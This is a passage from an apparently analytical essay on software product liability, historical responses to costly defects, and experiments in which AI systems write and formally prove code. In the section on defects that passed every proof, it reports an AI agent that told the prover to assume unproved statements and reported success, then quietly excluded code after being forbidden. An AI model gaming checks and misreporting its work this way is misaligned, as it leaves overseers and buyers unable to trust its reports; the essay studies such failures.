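Which firm is legally liable may also make little difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other firms. In an extension of the model, making the provider liable for accidents leaves everyone's investment and profits unchanged, because the provider recovers the cost by charging its customers more. Simply moving liability to the developers of AI coding tools may therefore achieve little. But the result depends on the provider being able to pass on its costs easily, and real contracts may not adjust that easily.

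### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that for many widely sold products, liability probably costs more than it saves, even if it makes the products safer. Manufacturers already have reasons to be careful, because dangerous products lose customers and attract regulators. The benefit of liability is therefore only the safety it adds beyond this, and studies of aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found no measurable improvement. Insurance already compensates many victims, and lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell cite American estimates that victims receive between 37 and 57 cents of each dollar that defendants pay.

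They consider the case for liability stronger where market forces and regulation are weak, as with products that sell in small numbers. It is also stronger for harm to people who aren't the firm's customers, since they can't punish it by buying elsewhere.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that Polinsky and Shavell demand strong proof that liability works but accept much weaker evidence for markets and regulators. Markets can be slow to respond. For example, defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before a recall. Lawsuits also uncover the dangers that customers and regulators then react to, so removing liability would weaken both markets and regulation. If liability and regulation did duplicate each other, that would be as good a reason to abolish regulation as to abolish liability.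 Goldberg and Zipursky also believe that people have a right to hold a manufacturer accountable for wrongfully injuring them, whatever the effect on safety.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell replied that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They added that their critics had cited no study showing that liability reduced accidents and had not discussed its costs, which must be considered before calling the case for liability easy.

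Software fits the conditions for useful liability better than aircraft do, because a household can't judge the code in a thermostat, while an airline can investigate the safety of a plane. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already regulates software security, so liability may add less for security flaws than for ordinary programming errors, which the act mostly doesn't cover.

Cheaper proofs would also weaken Polinsky and Shavell's argument. Suppose fear of losing customers has already led the controller firm to pay for review, so that the total cost of care and harm is €2.7m. The law then makes the firm liable for all the harm, and each side spends a third of the damages on litigation, as in one of Polinsky and Shavell's calculations. If a proof costs €3m, the firm still narrowly prefers review, so liability prevents no floods and adds €1.6m in legal costs. If a proof costs €1m, the firm buys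 it, and the total falls to about €1.7m, including legal costs. In this example, liability is worthwhile only if proofs are cheap enough for the firm to buy one.

Goldberg and Zipursky would object that this calculation ignores the flat owner's right to redress. That right is a reason to have liability however much proofs cost, but it creates demand for proofs only if enough owners bring claims.

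## What happened when defects became costlier in the past

Nobody yet has the software figures that the economic models require, such as the share of harm that a firm will pay for, but past increases in the cost of defects show how firms have responded. Economists have studied several of these increases statistically, but their studies measured research spending, patents, new products or crime reports, and none counted proofs. Industry histories show whether firms turned to proof, but each is a single case with several possible causes.

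### Liability costs and research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, when liability insurance had become much more expensive. They found that liability costs at the sample average raised research intensity by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent about 4.6%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which fits the growing number of claims about defective designs. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative.

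The study's main weakness is that it compares different firms rather than the same firms before and after a change in the law. In the 2012 review *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales, and suspects that courts dislike novel products. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because innovation increases liability. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate.

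More research doesn't necessarily make products safer either. The review cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd of American states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000. The reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of things that prevent deaths, such as medicines. States that passed reforms may also have differed in other ways, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that more liability always improves safety.

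### Doctors, suppliers and device makers

The medical device industry provides better evidence because changes in liability affected doctors, suppliers and manufacturers at different times. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied all three.

From the 1980s, many American states capped damages for pain and suffering, which made malpractice claims less costly for doctors. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that inventors in states with such caps filed significantly fewer patents for medical devices. In the working paper, which covers 1985 to 2005, they estimate the fall at about 14%, most of it after five years. They found no fall in patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which the caps should not have affected. The effect was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics.

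Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce that risk, so inventors develop more of them. This is the closest statistical parallel to AI developers' situation under the directive. The developer of a coding tool is like the device inventor, and the firm that sells heating controllers is like the doctor. If the parallel holds, liability on the controller firm alone could still change what the AI developer works on, although it might take years. The study can't show whether the missing devices would have made patients safer. It found no effect on the most valuable patents, judged by how often later patents cited them.

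Liability for suppliers had the opposite effect. In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. DuPont and other large suppliers, which earned little from implants, began to withdraw from the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found a large fall in implant patents. Their 2019 version estimated the fall at 36% relative to other medical devices, using patents from 1985 to 1995 and excluding the two kinds of implant at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers, so falling demand for implants is less likely to have been the cause.

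In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where large companies supply many small ones that may go bankrupt when claims arrive. An AI company facing claims over heating controllers could train its model to produce proofs or forbid customers to use the model for such controllers. Forbidding that use is much cheaper if those customers bring in little revenue.

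The third study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), examined lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. It followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors were also less likely to apply in that category, by about half as much, but the firm's other products were unaffected. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications returned to their old level around two years after a lawsuit ended.

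Firms seem to have delayed safer redesigns partly because a claimant's lawyer could present one as evidence that the old design was defective. A software firm can hardly stop updating its product for seven years. In Europe it would also have less reason to stop, since under the directive a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

The new devices appear to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and firms filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they couldn't measure how often a device failed, only how severe the reported problems were.

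They also found that lawsuits depend on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some firms report problems through a system hidden from the public, which collected 5.8 million reports. Public reports made a lawsuit more likely, while additional hidden ones made no difference. Similarly, a household whose heating fails because of a software defect may never learn that a thousand others had the same fault. If owners can't point to other customers' complaints, even strict liability may lead to few claims.

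### Breach-notification laws

American breach-notification laws made poor security more costly for firms without making them pay for all the harm it caused. A firm that loses personal data has to tell the people affected, which costs money and damages its reputation. California passed the first such law, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. States adopted the laws at different times, and the paper used this variation to compare identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009, allowing for permanent differences between states and for national trends.

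Identity theft may have fallen because firms improved their security or because people who received a letter froze their credit, and the study can't separate the two. Counting breaches wouldn't help, since many became public only because the laws required it. Romanosky and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the study, which put the effect at 5.7%, that their data cover all identity theft, including theft that begins with a stolen wallet. If breaches cause about a third of identity theft and the laws affect only that third, a 6% fall in the total would mean that theft from breaches fell by about 18%, which seems a lot for laws that mainly require letters.

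Later studies reached different conclusions. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) covers the adoption of these laws in all 50 states up to 2018 and finds no fall in the number or size of breaches, or any longer-term fall in data misuse. Kesari (2024) used identity theft reports since 2000 to compare the effects of different provisions. Basic disclosure duties and a right for victims to sue had small effects. Laws that also required firms to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%.

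Kesari's result is the most useful here. Victims of a data breach can rarely show which firm lost the data a thief used, so a right to sue adds little to what the firm expects to pay. A regulator who receives every notification doesn't have this problem. By analogy, the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may do more for security than the new liability rules, at least where victims can't trace their losses to a particular product.

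### How often people used the 1985 directive

The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old Product Liability Directive is the best available record of how often Europeans sued under strict liability. Researchers found 798 claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year for the whole EU. The yearly number rose from 30 to 59. About 60% of the claims succeeded. Claimants who lost most often failed to prove the defect (32% of rejections) or its link to the damage (21%). The development-risk defence accounted for 4% of rejections.

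Very few of the claims the researchers found involved software, and only one was for lost data. A Bulgarian user sought about €800 after an external hard disk failed, but lost because there was no proof that the files had ever been on the disk.

The count of 798 is certainly too low. In France, for example, the researchers could search only appeal judgments. Most out-of-court settlements are confidential, and more disputes ended in negotiation (46%) than in court (32%). Such figures are also uncertain: the German government recently estimated roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year in Germany alone, but that estimate probably includes many claims based on fault or contract.

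The old figures are also a poor guide to the new rules, which ease the two burdens behind most of the rejections and drop the €500 threshold. According to the evaluation, people with property damage made no claim in four out of five cases because their loss was below that threshold. Burst pipes cost far more than €500, but many smaller software failures would not.

The evaluation couldn't determine whether strict liability made European products safer, because no comparable data exist from before 1985. It found no remarkable differences between the countries that had restricted the development-risk defence and the others. If tougher rules had changed firms' behaviour much, this comparison might have shown it, though the data were too thin to reveal a small effect.

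### The Pentium division bug

Defects became expensive for different reasons in the histories that follow. At Intel, customers made a defect expensive. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor was getting some divisions slightly wrong. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table of 1,066 entries, and five of them were missing. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

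Intel had already found the error and planned to correct it quietly in later chips. It estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, so even a billion random tests would have had about a 90% chance of missing the error. At first, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed precise arithmetic. Customers were furious, and IBM stopped selling computers with the chip. In December, Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked, and took a charge of $475 million.

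Chipmakers turned to proof fairly quickly after Intel's recall. In 1995, Intel's competitor AMD, which had suffered no recall, had logicians prove that the division program of its next processor was correct. Intel built up its own formal verification of arithmetic over the following years. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that proof had become the main method of checking the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions, and that they had dropped one standard kind of testing for that part. The work took about twenty person-years, roughly as much as seL4, but Intel could spread the cost over a very large number of chips.

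The recall wasn't the only cause. Processors were becoming too complex to test well by simulation, and during the 1980s researchers had found much better ways to reason about circuits by computer. Engineers also had a specification ready, because a 1985 international standard defined the correct result of each arithmetic operation. Chipmakers also couldn't send out an update to correct a table etched into silicon.

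A second Pentium bug supports the last point. In 1997, programmers found that a short, invalid instruction could freeze the processor. Operating system makers could work around it in software, so there was no recall. Similarly, most software firms can usually fix an error after release for much less than $475 million.

Liability law played only a small part. Some customers sued, but pressure from buyers and the press led to the recall. The EU directive would have done little for those buyers either.

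### Certification in aviation

Aircraft makers can't sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, and they have to justify its software as part of that process. They usually do so using DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Software whose failure could cause a crash is level A and has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D.

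Testing to level A is expensive because engineers have to show, for each decision in the code, that every condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high, the pump is running and the pilot hasn't overridden it. Two tests could cover both outcomes, but level A requires at least four, and an airliner's software contains a very large number of such decisions.

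A supplement called DO-333 lets a firm meet some of these objectives with proofs instead of tests. The firm must use a method that can't prove a false property, and it must justify the assumptions behind its proofs. It also has to show that its requirements are complete and that the code does nothing they don't call for, which deals with part of the specification gap. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about a program doesn't cover a faulty connection to a sensor.

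Airbus had begun even earlier, under the previous version of the standard, which already allowed alternative methods. It used proofs in place of some tests of small program units for the A380. In 2013, Yannick Moy and colleagues described Airbus's work and similar work at Dassault as a practical alternative to testing. Most makers of aircraft software still rely mainly on tests, which their engineers and regulators know well.

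The credit for avoided tests lowers the share of harm a firm must bear before a proof is worth buying. In the earlier example of two million heating controllers, a firm would buy a €1m proof only if it bore more than 35% of the harm. If the proof also let it drop tests costing €0.4m, the threshold would fall to about 17%. Neither the liability directive nor the Cyber Resilience Act currently offers such a saving.

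Certification has limits too. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had asked for, so a proof that it met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes unless someone had first questioned the requirement to trust one sensor.

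Liability was the main pressure on manufacturers of private aircraft, and the outcome was very different. Accident rates in American general aviation were falling steadily. According to Viscusi, pilot error caused 85% of crashes, but victims or their families sued the manufacturer after 90% of them. By the 1990s, the industry had almost stopped production. In 1994, Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna later resumed making small piston aircraft. When liability bears little relation to a product's safety, the manufacturer gains little from proving anything about the product and may do better to leave the market.

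### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. It often controls money directly. Anyone can read the code of most large contracts, and someone who finds an error can take the money within seconds. Courts have rarely made developers pay for such losses. Users normally bear them, though developers lose fees, reputation and often the value of their own digital tokens.

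An early case was The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Its code sent out money before reducing the recipient's balance. In June 2016, an attacker used a contract that called the fund again in the middle of a payment, which let the attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly. The loss was worth over $50 million at the time. Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the ledger to reverse the theft, but they have not done this for later thefts.

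Formal verification then spread further in smart contracts than in most kinds of software, but unevenly. In 2020, the firm Runtime Verification proved properties of the contract that takes deposits from people who help run Ethereum, and found errors in the process. Large lending services such as Aave and Compound have paid the verification firm Certora to check their contracts. More commonly, projects have outside experts audit the code for a few weeks, and often also offer a reward to anyone who reports a bug, though many small projects do neither.

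Even several audits can miss a serious error. On 3 November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer, whose contracts had been audited by four firms, including Certora. Balancer's program rounded numbers when it converted between tokens, and the resulting error was negligible for normal amounts. The attacker reduced the balances in a pool to a few of the smallest possible units, where rounding could shift a value by several per cent, and then exploited the error many times in one transaction.

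Trying to prove that nobody can gain from a series of trades would have exposed this, provided the model included the exact rounding. Such a property is much harder to prove than one about a single trade. The failure shows that a customer who sees a verification firm's name on a report still has to ask what the firm proved, but it is not an argument against verification itself.

Smart contracts are also unusually easy to verify. They are short, and some of their most important properties can be stated in one sentence, such as that no user can withdraw more than they own. Projects often hold large sums long before they have many employees, so they can afford outside experts. These features could explain the spread of proof just as well as the lack of a legal remedy does.

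The biggest thefts often don't exploit flaws in a smart contract's code. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page where its staff approved transfers. Proving the contract's code correct would not have prevented this, so a project with a fixed budget may protect its users better by securing its keys and computers than by paying for proofs.

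### Toyota and unintended acceleration

Of these histories, the Toyota litigation is the most similar to a case under the new directive, because the harm was physical and the victims were private individuals. In September 2007, a Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma. The driver, Jean Bookout, was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout sued, as did Schwarz's family, arguing that software had opened the throttle.

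The software expert Michael Barr examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs and told the jury that it was badly structured. He said that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle, and that Toyota's safeguards might not react. Nobody could show that this had happened in Bookout's car, since such a failure would leave no trace. In 2011, NASA engineers had found no electronic fault that explained the reports of sudden acceleration, though they couldn't rule one out.

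In October 2013, the Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, and soon began to settle hundreds of similar cases. It had won a trial in Los Angeles over another fatal Camry crash earlier that month, so the outcome of the remaining cases was uncertain. The Oklahoma case showed that a jury can hold a manufacturer liable for poor code even when no one can identify the bug that caused the accident.

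The $3 million was small compared with Toyota's other costs. Toyota agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners who said their cars had lost value. In 2014, it paid another $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, neither of which involved software. The EU directive would cover the injury and death in Oklahoma but not the lost resale value.

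The most visible technical change was the brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Toyota had introduced it widely by 2011, before the verdict, and the settlement with owners extended it to about three million older cars. It works whether the unwanted acceleration comes from a floor mat, a pedal or many kinds of software error, and it costs far less than verifying the whole throttle program. The economic model compared testing, review and proof, but didn't include ways to limit the damage from an error. A simple mechanical thermostat could do the same for a heating controller by switching on the boiler near freezing, whatever the software does.

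Carmakers also adopted more demanding development processes, but the verdict was probably not the reason. Their main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011 after years of preparation. For the most critical functions, it recommends formal verification but recommends less rigorous methods more strongly. Toyota's researchers published problems for testing verification tools on engine software in 2014, but formal verification didn't become a routine part of making a car.

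### The histories compared

| History | What made defects costly | Proof or something cheaper? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium bug | A recall after pressure from customers; liability was minor | Proof, for arithmetic and later more of the processor | Complex chips, better methods, a ready specification, no way to update silicon |
| Airliner software | The regulator's approval | Proof for some parts, mainly tests elsewhere | Proof replaces expensive tests |
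| Private aircraft | Liability | Neither: firms almost stopped production | Claims followed crashes, whatever their cause |
| Smart contracts | Immediate and mostly irreversible theft; little liability | Proof for some large projects; audits and rewards for most | Short programs, simple properties, well-funded projects |
| Toyota | Liability, lost sales and a criminal investigation | Brake override, settlements and better processes | An industry standard already on its way |

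The five cases in the table are well known, so they leave out industries where defects became expensive but nobody wrote about the result. Those industries probably produced fewer proofs, so the table probably makes proof look like a more common response than it is.

Proof spread furthest where the producer could state the required property briefly and where fixing an error after release was difficult or useless. In aviation, it also saved the firm money on other checks. Liability for harm to consumers creates none of these conditions. It raises the cost of an error, but in the two cases where it was a major pressure, firms left the market or chose a cheaper safeguard. Some of the losses that mattered most in the other cases, those from the Pentium's wrong results and from thefts from smart contracts, were mostly pure economic loss, which the EU directive doesn't cover.

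The maker of the heating controller would therefore probably begin with a mechanical frost thermostat, more tests around the limits and an update system that can quickly reverse a bad release. It might then prove the correctness of a small function, such as the setpoint, whose specification takes two lines. Verifying all of the controller's software would make sense mainly if the proof replaced other expensive work or if large customers insisted on it.

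These past cases are a poorer guide to what firms will do when proving software correct is cheap. Intel and Airbus relied on scarce specialists, and Toyota chose the brake override at a time when verifying a throttle program would have taken experts years. If an AI system can do that work in a few days, some firms that would once have settled for a cheaper safeguard may buy a proof as well.

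## Experiments in which AI writes and proves code

AI systems can now prove facts about large amounts of existing software within weeks. Most of these proofs show only that a program won't crash, not that it does what its users need, and people have found defects in software that had passed every proof. Proof may therefore be cheap enough for many firms to buy, but the cheapest kind covers only some of the harm they could be liable for.

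### The starting point

The seL4 team proved that the C code meets its whole specification. This took about half a working day per line, or roughly €200 at €400 a day. A second project of the same kind would have been cheaper, because about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Excluding that work, the cost was about €110 per line.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reports an early large-scale test of AI models on writing and proving code. The models received formal specifications and had to produce a program and a proof for each. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of zeros and ones, and prove that the result always equals their sum. When the proof checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to a limit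 of five attempts in total.

Models without special training solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. The Lean collection included thousands of tasks that the others lacked, so the gaps don't reflect only differences between the languages. Most tasks involved a single function, and the model received a ready-made specification. A few of the specifications that the researchers inspected by hand allowed trivial solutions.

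These success rates are now out of date. Models were already improving quickly, and the share of existing Dafny programs they could prove had risen from 68% to 96% over the previous year.

### Proving that real libraries don't crash

By October 2026, researchers were using AI to write proofs about widely used software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a study by Anthropic with the formal-methods company Theorem, reports proofs about 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software.

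Writing specifications for so many libraries would normally take a long time, but the fuzz tests already contained usable ones. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes random bytes to the library, for example as an image to open. The tester expects the program to exit normally whatever the bytes are. Anthropic and Theorem turned that expectation into a theorem:

```
fuzz test:   for each input tried,         the program exits normally
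theorem:     for every input under 64 MB,  the program exits normally
```

Exiting normally rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks programmers wrote into the code) and memory-safety errors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, and attackers can often use one to take over a device. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

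Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points, and Rocq's proof checker accepted the proofs. The proofs cover the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out, rather than the source code that programmers read. They therefore don't depend on the compiler, which can introduce errors when it translates source code into instructions, even if a proof about the source code is valid.

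Proofs at this level are extremely long, though a buyer doesn't have to read them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with 23 per line of C in seL4.

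The whole project took a few weeks. The volume of text allows a very rough estimate of the price. Suppose that Claude wrote every line itself, that a line takes 15 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), and that a million tokens cost $25. The final proof for the 18,000-instruction program would then cost $225. Claude must also have read code, reasoned and discarded failed attempts, so the true cost could easily be 100 times higher. Even then, it would be $22,500, or $1.25 per instruction. (All these assumptions are guesses, including the factor of 100.)

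Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs. If a library needed a fix, a proof could hold only for the repaired version, so a firm that still ships the old version gains nothing from the proof.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The 239 entry points are only those that Anthropic proved. It also published specifications for targets that it could not prove. The mathematical model behind the proofs covers programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the study's acknowledgment that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library.

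The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to work on x86, which is harder. Even the routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version they had to analyse, compared with 14 and four in the RISC-V version. In about six weeks, they built a model of x86 programs under Linux and proved a security property of one complete program. Leip lists the assumptions: the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem would also still hold if the program crashed while starting up. A firm that relied on such a proof in court would have to show that the customer's device met those assumptions.

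The most important limitation is the choice of property to prove. The heating controller's faulty setpoint function never crashes, so a proof that it never crashes would succeed even though the fault lets the pipes freeze. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding such bugs with AI models and reports that the simplest worked best. A cheap AI review may therefore be the main competitor to a proof for errors of this kind.

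AI can also prove stronger properties when someone supplies them. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the public standard for its format. This result is much closer to what Intel proved about arithmetic than to a proof that a program won't crash.

Keles therefore objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and wants people to name the property they have proved and everything the proof assumes. In the Anthropic and Theorem study, those assumptions include the models of the processor and of Linux, which are large and could contain mistakes. Keles credits that study with stating such limitations, along with Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof Code, which concerns the encrypted messaging system Signal. Harmonic, an AI company known for its mathematical prover Aristotle, now also verifies C programs and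 hardware designs. With several companies offering verification, a firm that wants a proof is unlikely to have to accept one AI developer's prices.

### The zlib proof, step by step

A separate zlib project set out to prove that the library does its job. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib from C to Lean with little human guidance. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by one of Lean's developers, describes four steps:

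1. Claude wrote a clean, readable version of the compression format in Lean.
2. This version passed the original library's tests.
3. Claude stated the main properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Work began on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same as the readable one. This step was unfinished when the essay appeared.

The main theorem concerns a round trip. A very simple compressor might turn "AAAAAB" into "5A1B", and its decompressor should turn "5A1B" back into "AAAAAB". The theorem guarantees this for zlib's much more complicated method:

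```
for every file d under 1 GB and every compression level k:
    decompress(compress(d, k)) = d
```

Claude chose the 1 GB limit because it needed some bound on the number of steps in the calculation to complete the proof, and this one worked. The limit is unrelated to zlib, and according to the essay, a human engineer would probably have removed it.

This guarantee is valuable to someone who stores family photos, because it means that compression can't damage them. But the equation would still hold if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, and then no file would get smaller. Only the tests in step 2 give some assurance that the program uses the zlib format. The theorem also covers only files that compress produced, so it doesn't establish what decompress does with a file designed to cause harm.

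### The bugs in the proved zlib

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked a verified Lean program with 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. The theorems and documentation had been removed from the code so that the agent wouldn't learn that it was verified and give up early. More than 105 million runs produced no memory error in the Lean code itself, but the agent found two bugs in the code around it.

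One bug was in Lean's runtime, a supporting program in C++ that reserves memory, among other things. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit number can't go above about 18 billion billion, after which it starts again from zero. A malicious archive of only 156 bytes could set n to the maximum, so that 24 + n came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

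The other bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives. If an archive was labeled as containing several billion gigabytes, the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program checks the labeled size against the size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the Lean version.

One bug was in unproved code and the other was in the tools the proof depended on. The result is still favourable evidence for proof itself, since the proved part survived an attack that would probably have broken an ordinary C program. A court would care less about where the bugs were, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it builds into its product. Proofs about compiled programs have an advantage here, because the compiled code includes the runtime, so the proof has to account for it.

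### Defects that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge*, the July 2026 account of AI-written security software, describes defects in code that the prover had checked. The software consists of almost 78,000 lines of Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proofs, and AI agents wrote nearly all of it. The prover broke the required properties into 49,280 small statements and confirmed every one. These properties amounted to full correctness for a few modules, but for most they ruled out only run-time errors, such as a number too large for its storage.

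One defect was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM's encoder packs a message into a series of numbers, and the number of bits packed into each depends on which of the standard's parameter sets the user has chosen. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest set. The code passed every proof and the published test cases for the smallest set, but the test cases for the larger sets revealed the error.

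The other was in SSH, a protocol for secure connections. Both computers calculate their encryption keys by combining the same values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

```
standard:  hash(K, H, X, session)
agent:     hash(K, X, H, session)
```

The connection still seemed to start properly because the opening exchange doesn't use these keys. But the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an established implementation. If the agent's software had been tested only against copies of itself, both sides would have had the same error and the test would have passed.

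The study concludes that proof could not have caught either defect. That is true of the proofs it ran, but a specification with the correct order of values would have exposed the swapped keys. However, the agent also writes the specification. If it misreads the standard, it may write the same mistake into both the code and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. A person comparing the specification with the standard could catch the mistake, as could a test against someone else's software, because neither check relies on the agent's reading of the standard.

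The agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some statements about another encryption method. It told the prover to assume them and reported success. After the human supervisor forbade this, it began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. Banning all exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A buyer therefore has to search a proof for assumptions and exclusions as well as run the checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen their models' answers for similar tricks.

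### What a line of proof costs now

In the study, FrodoKEM, the other encryption method and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. The SSH module alone has 3,800 lines, so the average was at most about 15 seconds of supervision and four cents in fees per line. If supervision costs €50 an hour, the total is at most about €0.25 per line.

This cannot fairly be compared with the €110 or €200 for seL4, because the three modules have proofs only against run-time errors. A fairer comparison, also from the study, is that a junior developer needed about six weeks to write FrodoKEM and prove the same kind of property, whereas supervising the agent took about six hours. After allowing for review and the time spent developing the agent's instructions, the study estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving. The estimate is based on one module and one developer,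 so it shows little more than the order of magnitude.

Even such a large saving may not lead a firm to buy a proof. Suppose the price of a proof for the two million heating controllers falls by a factor of 30, from €3m to €0.1m, but the proof only rules out crashes. If crashes cause 10% of the floods, the proof prevents €0.4m of the €4m in expected harm. Human review costs €0.3m and prevents €1.6m. A firm that bears less than 19% of the harm will then rely on testing, and a firm that bears more will pay for review. The proof is never the cheapest option. If crashes cause half of the floods, however, the firm will buy the proof once it bears more than 5% of the harm. (These figures are invented, apart from the size of the saving.)

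Large programs remain difficult to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used projects of under 200,000 lines safer to fund, and projects of more than a million lines high-risk. A heating controller has far fewer than 200,000 lines, while a modern car or a web browser has far more than a million. The paper also warns that users may not adopt verified code once it exists.

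### Proving the wrong program

Most firms write software in languages such as Python that have no established proof tools, so an AI agent first has to translate the program into a language such as Dafny. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested this approach on 103 correct and 103 buggy Python programs, half of them no more than seven lines long. When a single agent did the whole job with a verifier, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. Buggy programs can pass because the verifier checks only what the agent gives it, and the agent's translation can leave out the bug.

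Lahiri's remedy is to divide the work into stages, so that the agent translates the program before it sees what it must prove and can't tailor the translation to the proof. This method produced a verdict for 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. An AI model asked for its opinion on every program was right 72% of the time.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from preconditions, which are assumptions about the inputs a program will receive. A function that averages a list of numbers, for example, works only if the list isn't empty. A proof about the heating controller might assume that the owner's phone never requests less than 5 degrees. The faulty setpoint function would then pass, because its error appears only when that assumption is false. The injured owner's expert should therefore read a proof's preconditions first.

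### Whether the difficulty has only moved

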